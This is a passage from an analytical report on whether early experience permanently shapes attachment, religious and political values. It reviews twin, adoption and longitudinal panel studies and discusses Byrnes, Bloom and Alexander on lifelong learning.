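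In the Minnesota study, infant attachment also predicted the emotional quality of romantic relationships in early adulthood, but apparently through a chain of later experiences. Secure infants tended to get on better with other children at primary school, then to have closer friendships in adolescence and better relationships with partners in adulthood. King and colleagues suggested a similar chain for the foster children in Bucharest. If the effect works this way, infancy matters because it makes certain later experiences more likely, and a child who was insecure at one but made good friends at eight might do as well as anyone.

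The largest study began in 1991, when the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development recruited 1,364 newborns and their families near ten American cities and towns. Dugan and colleagues report on the 705 who took part again between the ages of 26 and 31. Their families were mostly ordinary, although the participants were better educated than Americans in general. The researchers had their analysis plan peer-reviewed before they looked at the adult data, so they could not pick only the favorable results.

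| Childhood measure | When measured | Share of differences in adult attachment explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's sensitivity, as rated by observers; conflict and closeness, as rated by mothers | 6 months to 18 years | about 2–3% |
| Mother's warmth and hostility, as rated by the child | about 12 to 18 years | 8–30% for attachment to the mother; 6% on average for the rest |
| Quality of friendship with a best friend, as rated by the child | about 9 to 18 years | 4% of anxiety and 10–11% of avoidance with partners and friends |

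Explaining 3% of the differences corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. If we split people at the median on both measures, about 55% of those with better early care would be in the more secure half as adults, compared with 45% of those with worse care. For childhood friendships and adult avoidance, the figures would be about 61% and 39%.

Dugan and colleagues conclude that early experiences with caregivers play a "foundational and enduring role" in adult attachment. "Enduring" is fair, since the associations with mothers' care were small but appeared in almost every adult relationship. "Foundational" is harder to defend, because their "early level" of a mother's sensitivity is an estimate for the middle of the period from six months to 15 years, so it can't separate care in infancy from care in the school years. They also didn't use the infants' Strange Situation classifications as a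 predictor.

The results for mothers also depend on how researchers handle family background. Before controls were added, a mother's sensitivity was associated with all ten adult attachment scores. After the researchers controlled for income, the mother's education, race and sex, five of these associations were no longer significant, including those with anxiety and avoidance in close relationships generally. The associations with mother-child conflict remained significant after the same controls, but a difficult child can cause conflict as well as be affected by it. None of the associations with fathers' observed sensitivity remained significant.

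Warmth and hostility had larger effects than observed sensitivity, which might mean that adolescence matters more than early childhood. But participants supplied both the ratings of their parents and the adult scores, so a negative view of their family could have affected both.

Friendship offers clearer evidence that later experience makes a difference. People whose friendships improved more between middle childhood and the end of school were less avoidant with partners and friends at around age 29, even compared with people whose friendships had been equally good on average. This is hard to explain if a template formed in infancy determines adult attachment, although friendships may also have improved because the child was becoming more secure anyway.

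A test of a sensitive period has to compare the same experience at different ages, and one result does this. Participants who had a supportive boyfriend or girlfriend at 18 were less avoidant with partners as adults, while those who had one at 12 were more avoidant. Only 115 participants were in a relationship at 12, and twelve-year-olds with serious relationships are unusual in other ways, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

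### What changes attachment

Serious misfortune seems to disrupt attachment. In *Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood*, 8 of the 18 people whose mothers had reported events such as a life-threatening illness, a parent's psychiatric disorder or abuse changed classification, compared with 7 of the other 32. The paper reports this difference as significant, but with so few people the result depends on the test, and a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.1. Jones and colleagues found signs that family conflict and parents' separation made adolescents' attachment less stable. In the meta-analysis of 127 papers, secure children in high-risk families were more likely to become insecure, while insecure children in such families usually stayed insecure.

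Simply Psychology's *Do Life Events Lead to Enduring Changes in Adult Attachment Styles?* describes a study by Fraley and others that tracked the same adults before and after events in their lives. Comparing people who went through an event with people who didn't can't show whether the event changed anyone for long. Many events shifted people's attachment at first, but on average people later drifted back towards where they had been, as the prototype model predicts, though some changes lasted.

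Lasting relationships may affect attachment more than single events do. Fraley's laboratory at the University of Illinois reports that people in long relationships tend to be more secure, though secure people may also be better at keeping a partner.

Earned security, in which adults are secure despite describing bad childhoods, looks like the best evidence that people can overcome a bad start, but many of these adults may have had little to overcome. Roisman and colleagues cite earlier research in which earned-secure adults parented as effectively as adults who remembered happy childhoods, but had more symptoms of depression. Depression can make people remember their childhoods as worse than they were. Dugan writes in Scientific American's *How Childhood Relationships Affect Your Adult Attachment Style* that faulty memory and emotional bias distort what adults report about their childhoods.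 Roisman and colleagues compared their participants' accounts with observations made over 23 years and found that the adults who described bad childhoods had not had less supportive mothers.

There is less evidence on deliberate change. Patients often finish therapy less anxious about their relationships, and there is some evidence that adults who want to become more secure move in that direction over the following months. But people tend to seek help, or resolve to change, when they feel less secure than usual. Under the prototype model, they would then drift back to their usual level with or without therapy. A convincing test would assign people to therapy at random and measure them again several years after it ended, when a temporary effect should have worn off.

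### What a small correlation supports

A correlation of 0.15 or 0.20 between early care and adult attachment means that childhood gives some information about adult relationships, but far too little to predict how any particular child will turn out. The correlation also can't show that the early disposition resists change, because correlations could level off without a prototype.

In the revisionist model, new experience steadily replaces old, but the correlation with infancy decays to zero only if each year's experience is unrelated to the last. If a girl's mother is patient when she is one and still patient when she is fifteen, the girl's security is continually renewed. Across many families, the correlation between infancy and adolescence would level off well above zero, even though nothing from infancy had survived. At 18, most of the participants in the American study still lived in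 the homes where researchers had observed them as children. The follow-up at around 29 is a better test because most had left home, but many would still have been talking to the same mother by phone.

Genes can produce a plateau in the same way. An inherited tendency to worry may affect how a child behaves at one and how they feel about their partners at thirty. Researchers have argued for decades about whether infant classifications partly reflect temperament, with mixed results. Vicary and colleagues found that the Big Five personality traits did not account for the stability of attachment in adults, which makes it less likely that the prototype is just general personality. But genes could still influence attachment in ways that those traits don't capture. They could also explain part of the link with mothers' care, because a calm mother may both care for her child calmly and pass on genes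 for a calm temperament.

To show that an early prototype has a lasting effect, researchers would need to study people whose later surroundings differed sharply from their early ones. The institutional studies come closest, and in Bucharest later care predicted adolescents' expectations of other people better than early care did. Researchers need to study twins or adopted children to separate the influence of a home from that of the genes parents pass on.

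## Parents' influence after children leave home

For about eighteen years, parents praise some attitudes, punish others and choose much of what their children see. After the children leave home, other people reward their attitudes instead. If childhood reinforcement fixed people's values, adults who grew up in the same home should still resemble each other in those values more than their genes alone would explain. Researchers who measure this extra resemblance in twin and adoption studies find hardly any among adults in most personality traits. In religion and politics, it shrinks after people leave home but does not disappear.

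### How the method works

Identical twins share all their genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. Let A be the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and C the share that comes from the shared environment. In the simplest model:

correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = ½A + C

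A is therefore twice the gap between the two correlations, and C is the resemblance left over after subtracting A. The remainder, E, covers measurement error and experiences that twins do not share, such as different friends.

Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005) used this method in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, with 273 pairs of male twins from Minnesota, aged 33 on average. The men answered nine questions about topics such as prayer, churchgoing and whether they decided moral questions for religious reasons. The scores of identical twins correlated 0.62 and those of fraternal twins 0.42. So A is 2 × (0.62 − 0.42) = 0.40, C is 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22, and E is the remaining 0.38. The researchers' fuller model gave similar figures, 44% for genes and 18% for the shared environment.

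Adoption studies give more direct evidence because adopted children are normally no more closely related to their adoptive parents and siblings than to strangers. Any resemblance must therefore have a cause other than shared genes.

Twin estimates are only approximate. People may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, in which case the method counts some effects of the environment as genetic. Religious people also tend to marry each other. The men in Minnesota rated their mothers and fathers as very similar in religiousness (a correlation of 0.79). If such couples are also genetically alike in ways that affect religiousness, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the method counts some of their genetic resemblance as upbringing. These two errors work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

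### Religion from 14 to 33

The same men rated how religious they had been while growing up. The shared environment accounted for 56% of the differences in those ratings, and genes for 12%. The correlation between the men's religiousness and their parents' was about 0.75 when the men were young and about 0.35 when they were adults. These figures depend on memory, though, and a man who remembers a devout home may assume that he was devout too.

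Koenig, McGue and Iacono (2008), in *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood*, avoided this problem by questioning female twins at the time, one group at ages 14 and 18 and an older group at 20 and 25. The last column of the table converts their results into points on the 32-point religiousness scale, showing how much higher a twin would score if her home favoured religion one standard deviation more than average.

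| Age | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else | Effect of a more religious home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2% | 74% | 24% | 6.0 points |
| 18 | 21% | 55% | 24% | 5.7 points |
| 20 | 27% | 49% | 24% | 5.1 points |
| 25 | 46% | 30% | 24% | 4.2 points |

The percentages make the decline look steeper than it is because they are shares of variance, which is based on squared differences. The share due to upbringing falls by more than half between ages 14 and 25, but the effect in points falls by less than a third. The figure for 25-year-olds is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 9% to 49%), and the 14-year-olds and 25-year-olds were different people.

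Churchgoing lost its connection with upbringing faster. By age 20, the shared environment no longer explained any of the differences in how often the women attended services, although it still explained about half the differences on the full scale, which also covers prayer and the importance of faith. Some of what looks like a value in a teenager may only be obedience, since parents can make a fourteen-year-old go to church but can rarely do so with a twenty-year-old.

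The women's religiousness at 20 correlated 0.81 with their religiousness at 25. By the study's published estimates, about 0.38 of that correlation came from the shared environment, 0.35 from genes and 0.08 from everything else. Growing up in different homes therefore accounted for nearly half of the stability in how religious the women were relative to one another, and all of the family influence at 25 was carried over from 20. This is a lasting effect of upbringing, but many of the women probably still saw their parents and lived among people who shared their parents' faith.

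### Politics and personality

Political attitudes follow a similar course. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) followed twins through childhood and adolescence and added data from adult twins of various ages. Between ages 9 and 17, the family's influence grew markedly, and genes had no detectable effect. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and stayed about the same through the rest of adulthood. A 2014 meta-analysis of 12,000 twin pairs attributed 40% of the variation in political attitudes to genes, 18% to the shared environment and 42% to everything else.

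The genetic influence appeared in people who had moved out, which helps distinguish between two explanations. If age alone were the cause, moving out should make little difference. If people adjust to whatever rewards them, their own inclinations should show once their parents no longer control the rewards. But twins who leave home early may differ from those who stay, and the adults in the study were born in different decades, so some of the apparent change with age could be a difference between generations.

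The environment that siblings share matters least for personality. A 2015 meta-analysis of 134 studies found that genes account for about 40% of the differences between people in the five major personality traits, and nearly all the rest comes from experiences that siblings do not share and from measurement error. Two sisters raised by the same strict or easygoing parents are, on average, hardly more alike in extraversion than if they had grown up apart. Parents affect how children behave at home, but on these measures the effect has mostly disappeared by adulthood.

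The family's influence thus appears to persist more in values than in personality. Parents may be able to teach a child whom to vote for more easily than they can make a shy child outgoing. Adults can also more easily stay among people who share their family's politics than among people who reward their family's level of extraversion.

### Adopted children past the age of thirty

A study of adoptive families gives better evidence that parents can have a lasting influence on their children's politics. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2021) reports on seven political attitudes in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were all over thirty. For most of the attitudes, the study found that both parents had influenced their children through both genes and environment. The environmental influence was largest for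 political orientation and egalitarianism, while the genetic influence was largest for religiousness and social liberalism.

Research on voters in Sweden finds that adults who were adopted are more likely to vote if their adoptive parents do. They can't have inherited this habit genetically from their adoptive parents, so the claim that upbringing stops mattering once children leave home is too strong, at least for politics.

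It is less clear which attitudes families influence most. PsyPost describes a recent study in *Behavior Genetics* that found that upbringing strongly affected authoritarianism, meaning a preference for convention and obedience. A preference for some groups to dominate others depended more on personal experience outside the home. That preference is close to the opposite of egalitarianism, one of the two attitudes that Willoughby and colleagues found parents influenced most. The two studies used different questions and designs, so they may not conflict, but it would be unwise to rank values by how well parents can instil them.

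None of this shows that the adoptees' politics had become hard to change. They may have kept talking politics with their parents for thirty years, or settled in a town where most people agreed with them. Parents can also come to share their grown children's views. A test would require adoptees who had spent years among people who rewarded the opposite attitude.

### Byrnes on learning throughout life

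Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, thinks most people do get such experience. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning), he argues that low parental influence is what we should expect if people learn their preferences through reinforcement and never stop learning, even though it might seem to refute the idea that they learn this way.

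In his account, everyone is born with an inner reward system that determines what they find pleasant or unpleasant. A girl learns to act and think in ways that feel good around her parents, then learns again with her friends, and again as an adult. Inner reward systems differ between people, partly for genetic reasons, so adults drift towards preferences like those of their biological relatives. Genes can also work less directly. A commenter on the essay suggested that a child born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and could learn from experience to be anxious without inheriting a tendency to worry.

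Byrnes gives three reasons for rejecting, as a general rule, the rival account that children learn habits and then keep them whatever happens. The effects of parenting fade in twin and adoption studies, whole societies change their views, as Americans did on same-sex marriage, and many people behave quite differently with their families than with their friends. For example, a woman who is meek with her parents and outspoken with everyone else has learned two ways of behaving, each suited to its setting.

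He thinks that even if an early habit could in principle get stuck, ordinary life does a lot to loosen it, which he calls "shaking the jar", though he does not claim that every such habit is easy to unlearn. People move, change jobs and fall in love, and so try other ways of living at least a little. They then find out what suits them, including things their parents had hidden from them or made unappealing.

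Byrnes defended this view in an online exchange with Ruben Bloom, who helps run the discussion forum LessWrong. He argued that if a person tries something he did constantly as a child and finds it miserable and embarrassing two days in a row, he may not try it a third time and certainly won't try it a tenth. Byrnes also points to depression, in which adults lose the motivation to do things they have loved since childhood. Depression shows that old motives can collapse when the rewards disappear. But it can take the pleasure out of nearly everything at once, which ordinary experience almost never does, so it is weak evidence of how easily a person could unlearn one value while keeping the rest.

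### Accents and phobias

Byrnes grants two main exceptions and explains them differently. He thinks regional accents last because the learning rate in some part of the cortex falls towards zero after childhood. His impression is that learning rates stay high in the prefrontal cortex, which he thinks matters more for how a person thinks. If he is wrong about that, values could become fixed as accents do. Bloom's accent faded after he moved from Australia to the United States at 25, and he says that ten years later few people can guess where he is from.

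Childhood phobias, like that of the woman bitten by a dog, sometimes last for another reason. In Byrnes's terms, the reward has changed, but the link between reward and desire still works as before. The reward can change back, but only in a narrower range of circumstances. Byrnes could not immediately think of anything else that gets stuck in this way, but moral disgust may be another example. Someone who learned as a child to find a practice revolting may feel revulsion each time they encounter it, even if it proves harmless.

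### Why parents have less control than they seem to

The same essay gives a second reason why parents have little lasting influence, and this one applies even while the child is at home. Parents control praise, pocket money and punishment, but they cannot decide what the child enjoys.

Byrnes imagines a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding. The pleasure always follows the exact thought that caused it, perhaps 3,000 times a day, while his parents praise him for obedience only a few times a day. They can't see what he is thinking, so they sometimes praise him when he has misbehaved and not been caught. He may not enjoy the praise at all. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how a boy could grow up behaving well in front of his parents while privately learning to value defiance.

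### Bloom on surroundings that people choose

Bloom agrees that adults keep learning, since they acquire new skills, unlearn phobias and recover abilities after strokes. But he argues that early learning usually lasts because the circumstances that would overwrite it seldom arise. A politician, like the girl who learned to please people, may have picked a career that keeps rewarding an early love of approval. People also choose friends and spouses who share their attitudes.

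He adds that some rewards come only after long practice. An adult who never learned the violin would have to play badly for years before enjoying it, and so probably never starts. That adult could stay indifferent to playing for life without having lost any plasticity.

Byrnes accepts that people can miss things they would love because they never try them. His examples include living in Churubusco, Indiana, and becoming a soil conservation technician. He thinks such cases are exceptions, while Bloom thinks they are closer to the rule. Byrnes suspects that he and Bloom have different kinds of activity in mind, which seems right. Almost everyone gets to try being sociable or solitary, honest or dishonest, many times a year, but very few people who grew up in one religion spend a year seriously practicing another.

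Twin studies can test part of Bloom's argument. If parents start habits that their children later preserve by choosing suitable surroundings, children from the same home should stay alike as adults. They mostly do not stay alike in personality, which supports Byrnes. But they do stay somewhat alike in religion and politics, where people choose spouses, congregations and friends who agree with them. Bloom's explanation is therefore more plausible for values than the evidence on personality would suggest.

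### Alexander on early shocks

In *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander discusses preferences that persist despite plentiful contrary evidence. His example is a distant cousin who bit into a cherry tomato when he was very young. It burst in his mouth and upset him badly, and he still hates tomatoes in his thirties. Alexander calls this a trapped prior, a belief so strong that it colours each new experience, which then can't correct it.

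The learning rule used earlier in this report can show how that works. Suppose that what a person feels is a blend of what he expected, V, and the real reward, with weight *w* on the expectation:

felt reward = *w* × V + (1 − *w*) × real reward

Putting the felt reward into the rule gives:

new V = V + learning rate × (1 − *w*) × (real reward − V)

The filter has the same effect as a lower learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no filter, twenty harmless tomatoes would reduce a dislike of 1 to 0.12. With *w* at 0.9, they would reduce it only to 0.82. If *w* is 1, the dislike stays at 1 however many tomatoes he eats.

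Alexander points out that traumas can trap beliefs at any age. To explain why so many of his examples come from childhood, he suggests that children have higher learning rates. Engineers often train an AI system with large adjustments at first and smaller ones later, much as someone looking for the highest mountain on Earth might start with jumps of hundreds of miles and finish with steps of a few feet. A child's large adjustments are more likely to end in a trapped belief, and an adult can no longer make an adjustment big enough to escape it. The formula multiplies the two obstacles. If the adult's learning rate has also fallen from 0.1 to 0.02, the twenty tomatoes leave the dislike at 0.96.

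Alexander acknowledges that this does not explain why only some childhood frights have lasting effects. As a child, he once thought he would drown at a beach, which was surely worse than a tomato bursting, yet he now likes beaches as much as anyone. Genes might affect which frights last, but nobody could have predicted that he would recover from his and his cousin would still be affected by the tomato.

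A low estimate for shared environment is not evidence against trapped beliefs of this kind. The cousin's brother might have eaten the next tomato from the same bowl and enjoyed it. The effect would then make the brothers different and would count as E in a twin study. But the women's religiousness scores do set a rough limit on how much such experiences matter. Lasting effects of experiences that only one twin had should appear in the part of E that stays the same over time, which accounts for about 7% of the differences among the women at ages 14 to 18 and 8% at ages 20 to 25. A few women may have had an early experience that settled their faith for good, but such experiences cannot explain much of why women in general differ in religiousness.

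### Homes that the studies leave out

Byrnes explicitly excludes abuse and serious neglect, a necessary limit because ordinary twin and adoption studies include few such homes. Agencies also screen adoptive parents, which further narrows the range of homes in adoption studies. Discover magazine quotes a comparison of 409 adoptive and 208 non-adoptive families, in which the adoptive families varied 18% less in socioeconomic status and 41% less in the parents' disinhibitory psychopathology, a group of problems that includes antisocial behaviour and addiction.

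Restriction of this size would make an effect look smaller but would not hide it. If parents' antisocial behaviour and addiction explained 10% of the variation in some attitude among families generally, they would explain about 6% among adoptive families. The missing homes are a bigger problem, because no correction can estimate the effects of a kind of home that nobody in the sample grew up in. Severe deprivation had lasting effects on the Romanian adoptees, and a study of twins in Minnesota could not have found such effects.

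A low figure for shared environment also measures only differences between families. If every family in a town taught its children not to steal, and the lesson lasted for life, researchers would find no effect of upbringing on honesty, because no child had gone without the lesson. About 85% of the women in Koenig and colleagues' sample called themselves Christian. Growing up in Minnesota rather than Riyadh surely has a great deal to do with that, but comparing Minnesotan families with each other cannot show it. Early teaching that nearly all parents agree on could be the most durable kind, and these methods would not detect it.

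Twin studies also miss some effects that differ from child to child. Strict religious parents might make a compliant girl devout and drive a headstrong one out of the church. If temperament is partly genetic, identical twins would tend to react alike and fraternal twins differently. The standard calculation would then count the result as genetic, even though the upbringing caused it. Something like this may happen with voting. In the Swedish research, the adoptive home had a larger effect on adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote.

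Byrnes's two arguments also weaken each other. If parents never controlled what their children found rewarding, many children never acquired their parents' values and had nothing to unlearn when they left home. The fading of parental influence would then show only that external rewards are a poor way to instil a value. Churchgoing fits this reading well, but the broader measures of religion fit it less well, because Koenig and colleagues found that the men's inner religious life, such as prayer and the importance of faith, declined about as much as its outward signs. Some of the men probably did share their parents' beliefs and later lost them. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly as adults to learn how often that happens and how late in life it remains possible.

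## Values and political attitudes across adult life

Surveys that follow the same people over many years come closer to measuring values than the studies of institutions or attachment do. Most of these surveys start with adults, so they provide more evidence about what happens to values in adulthood than about how children acquire them.

### Measuring values in children and adults

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up the most widely used list of human values. Its ten values include achievement, tradition, self-direction (deciding for oneself) and benevolence (caring for the people one is close to). Schwartz arranged them in a circle because someone who cares a lot about one value usually also cares about its neighbours, and cares less about the values on the opposite side. People who want power over others, for instance, tend to put less weight on equality.

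Young children can't answer the questions used with adults, so psychologists show them pictures that illustrate each value and ask which values matter most to them. From about six or seven, children's answers form roughly the same circle as adults' answers, which suggests that they understand the task. Their priorities shift more from year to year than adults' do, though careless answering probably accounts for some of that.

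Two-year-olds are too young to be surveyed about their values, and the Bucharest foster children joined their new families before the age of three. Claims that values become fixed in the first few years of life are therefore very hard to test. Researchers have mostly tested a different claim, that people's outlook settles between about 15 and 25.

Values can still change in adulthood. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a large study in which people's values shifted in predictable ways with age. Rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another, can still be high if people shift together.

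Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed 11 years of surveys of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. They found few differences between people born at different times. If every generation kept the values of its youth for life, larger differences would be likely. But most of these people grew up in a peaceful and increasingly prosperous country, so their early experiences may have been too similar to affect them differently.

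### The formative years

The best-known study of political change in early adulthood began in the 1930s at Bennington, a women's college in Vermont. Most of the students came from well-off conservative families, while their teachers were largely liberal. Theodore Newcomb, a social psychologist who taught there, found that students became more liberal the longer they stayed. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students supported the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of those in their last two years.

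Researchers questioned the women again in the 1960s and in the 1980s, when, according to Grantome, they hoped to reach about 400 by telephone. Most had stayed liberal. This shows that people can drop the politics they grew up with at around twenty and keep their new views for fifty years. But the women who stayed liberal had often married liberal men and kept liberal friends. Because the people around them supported the views they had formed at college, the study can't show whether those views would have survived opposition.

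Research on civil rights workers has a similar problem. Erber, Hodges and Wilson note that these workers' political attitudes changed little over twenty years, but people who risked their safety for a cause when young probably chose friends who admired them for it.

*Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) compared two accounts of how openness to attitude change declines with age. On the "impressionable years" account, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then become much less so and stay that way. On the "increasing persistence" account, they become gradually more resistant throughout life. The study used surveys that questioned the same American voters more than once between 1956 and 1980, and the results favoured the impressionable years account.

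Young adults leave home, start work and meet people unlike their parents, but this greater exposure to new circumstances can't be the whole explanation for why their attitudes change more than older adults' do. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tests this explanation with Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon to resign in 1974. Americans of all ages lived through it, and young adults' attitudes were still more sensitive to it.

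This sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that plasticity falls with age. A fifty-year-old in 1974 had watched the parties for thirty years, so one scandal added little to what she already knew, while a twenty-year-old had much less to weigh it against. The animal judging whether its surroundings were safe likewise became harder to sway as it gained experience.

### When political events leave a mark

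Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, estimated how much events at each age affect how people later vote. They first had to separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a generation, an old problem that arises because age and birth year together determine the survey year (anyone who is 60 in 2012 was born in 1952). If sixty-year-olds vote differently from forty-year-olds, no amount of data on these three variables alone can fully separate the two effects.

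Their solution was to measure what each generation had lived through. They used the president's approval rating as a rough guide to whether events in a given year favoured Republicans or Democrats. For each year, they took the distance of the rating from 50% and reversed the sign if the president was a Democrat. Eisenhower, a Republican, averaged 71% in 1960, so that year scores +21. Kennedy, a Democrat, averaged 88% in 1961, which scores −38. A generation's leaning is then a running total:

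leaning = sum over all ages of (weight of events at that age × score for that year)

The researchers used 215,693 survey responses covering elections from 1960 to 2016 to estimate how much weight political events carry at each age. Events in early childhood had almost no weight. The weights were highest between the ages of 14 and 24, and at the peak, around 18, an event counted nearly three times as much as one later in life. A generation's preferred party was more or less settled by 40, although the weights did not reach zero until about 60.

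The pattern is much clearer for white voters. Among minority voters, the effect of these events was less than half as large, perhaps because Black voters supported Democrats so consistently and many immigrants were not in the country at 18. The researchers inferred the weight of childhood events from how people voted decades later, without interviewing them as children. Presidential approval also doesn't measure what parents teach at home, so the low weights before age 14 do not show that childhood has no effect on politics.

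White Americans born around 1952 show that a political preference can last and still be open to change. They were about 9 to 14 during the most popular years of the Kennedy and Johnson presidencies, which made them strongly Democratic. After 1968, events favoured Republicans for most of the next 25 years, gradually cancelling out this Democratic leaning in the model's running total. They still remained 5 to 10 percentage points more Democratic than white voters born in 1968, who grew up politically under Carter and Reagan.

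Pew Research Center found a similar pattern with a simpler comparison, grouping voters by who was president when they turned 18. Voters who turned 18 under Nixon were 56 to 61 in 2012, and their margin for Obama was still five points above the national average. A campaign manager can use a gap of that size, but you can infer very little from it about any one voter.

### What a third survey can show

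Generations can differ for decades even if many of their members change their minds, so researchers also need to follow individuals. Two surveys of the same person are not enough to establish whether her views changed. If a woman agrees in 2006 that the government should do more for the poor and disagrees in 2008, she may have changed her mind, or she may have been in a bad mood or ticked the wrong box.

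Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, therefore used three surveys of the same people, two years apart. They compared two models. In active updating, a change becomes the new starting point, so the second answer is the best guide to the third and the first adds nothing. In settled dispositions, people have a personal baseline and depart from it only temporarily. The first two answers are then equally informative, and their average is the best guide to the third. These resemble the revisionist and prototype models of attachment. A single formula covers both:

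expected third answer = *α* + *β* × (*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer)

Here *α* is a constant and *β* measures how predictable the answers are. If *φ* is 1, people update, and if it is 0.5, they have settled dispositions and return to a baseline. Suppose someone answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale, with *α* set to 0 and *β* to 1 for simplicity. Updating predicts a third answer of 4, while settled dispositions predict 3.

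They applied this to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, collected between 2006 and 2014 in the General Social Survey of American adults. For 75 of them, about 40%, they found no sign of lasting change. Most of the others showed only a little lasting change, with *φ* between 0.5 and 0.6.

One survey question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second surveys. If all these switches had been temporary, about half of the switchers, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third by chance. The actual number was 147, so Kiley and Vaisey conclude that they have evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

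The number of people who truly changed their minds is probably about twice that, because the 129 would include some of them. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the remaining 220 repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Those 37 people are 1.6% of the sample. If a different 1.6% or so changed every two years, more than a quarter of people would change their minds at least once in forty years. The figure would be lower for most opinions, because this question showed more updating than three quarters of the others.

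### Slow change looks like no change

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that errors in people's answers push *φ* towards 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nobody has a baseline and everyone's opinion drifts randomly and permanently. Every two years, a typical person's opinion drifts about a third as far as people typically differ from one another at the start, and just under 30% of the variation in first answers is error. The formula then gives a *φ* of about 0.57, well within the range they found. Yet the correlation between people's true opinions at 20 and at 60 would be only about 0.58. A *φ* just above 0.5 therefore can't rule out slow, continual change in everyone.

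Later studies reached different conclusions, partly for this reason. A second analysis, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), treated each question in each of the survey's three panels separately and compared how well the models fitted each person's three answers. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys from five countries, some lasting more than thirty years, and added a model in which each person moves steadily in one direction.

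| Study | Number of tests | Settled | Lasting change | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiley and Vaisey | 183 | 41% | 59% | none |
| Vaisey and Kiley | 536 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Lersch | 428 | 26% | 69% | 4% |

These figures are more consistent than they seem, because each test shows only whether any lasting change is detectable, and longer surveys with more people detect smaller changes. On average, the people in Lersch's data changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

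Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, split the variance in answers to 609 questions into stable differences between people, steady change within each person, and temporary fluctuation or error. After excluding fluctuation and error, they found that change within people accounted for a median of 9% of the remaining variance, and never more than 26%. Because variance is in squared units, a 9% share means people typically strayed from their own mid-survey position by about a third as much as they differed from one another.

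However, stable differences include the effects of everything that happened before the survey began. If a woman changed her religion at 35 and joined the survey at 40, the method counts her new religion as a stable difference. The 9% is a good estimate of how much adults change during the survey, but the other 91% can't be taken as the share fixed in childhood.

### Young adults and particular opinions

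Kiley and Vaisey also found that, of the 108 measures with some lasting change, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between younger and older people. Younger people usually changed more, but older people changed more on eight measures. For example, views about whether ageing parents should live with their children changed more later in life, presumably because few people in their early twenties have had to think about it.

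In the analysis, people's description of themselves as liberal or conservative changed lastingly only before about age 30. Their party support changed at all ages, and more than any other political opinion. Henry and Sears (2009) describe party identification as one of the most stable attitudes in long-term surveys. These findings can both be true because few people switch parties, but those who do tend to stay with their new party.

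Behaviour with some outside support was also more likely to change permanently. In the second analysis, half the tests on religious behaviour and 41% of those on social life favoured updating, compared with 16% overall. Someone who starts going to church makes friends who expect to see her there the next week, but nobody notices if she becomes slightly more trusting.

College may settle some opinions early. Edelmann and colleagues found that, for more than 80% of the questions, lasting change accounted for less of the variation in answers among American graduates than among non-graduates. They suggest that college leaves people with firmer views and makes them less open to new information. Alternatively, non-graduates may encounter at 35 some of the people and ideas that graduates encountered at 20. Openness would then depend less on age than on what a person had already encountered.

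### Same-sex marriage

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed too fast for generational replacement to explain it. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. If roughly 2% of the adult population were replaced each year by people turning 18, half the adults would be new after 25 years. Even if 80% of the newcomers supported same-sex marriage and only 30% of those they replaced had, replacement alone would have raised support by half of that 50-point difference, or 25 points. The actual rise was 43 points, so many people must have changed their minds.

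Surveys of individuals also show that adults' opinions are not fixed at 25. Answers to all six of Kiley and Vaisey's questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Macmillan Learning's *Young Adults’ Social-Political Beliefs Differ From Those of Their Elders* reports that most people became more accepting, whether they were young or old.

Support for legalizing marijuana also rose a great deal in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of lasting change in individuals and attribute the shift mainly to younger generations. Their method could miss lasting change, however, because a small rise in support shared by everyone would alter the formula's constant *α* but not *φ*. In their second analysis, at least one of the three panels did show lasting change on marijuana.

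Kiley and Vaisey think gay rights were different because the issue was prominent and because leading politicians, including President Obama, changed their positions. Many gay people had also come out to their families and colleagues, so millions of adults had repeated contact with someone who contradicted what they had learned about gay people as children. Most adults have less sustained experience of this kind on most other issues.

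It is less clear how many people changed a value. A grandmother who came to support same-sex marriage may always have valued fairness and family, and later learned that gay couples were missing out on them. She would then be applying the same values to more people, which is weaker evidence against values becoming fixed than a change in the values themselves.

### Why personality becomes more stable

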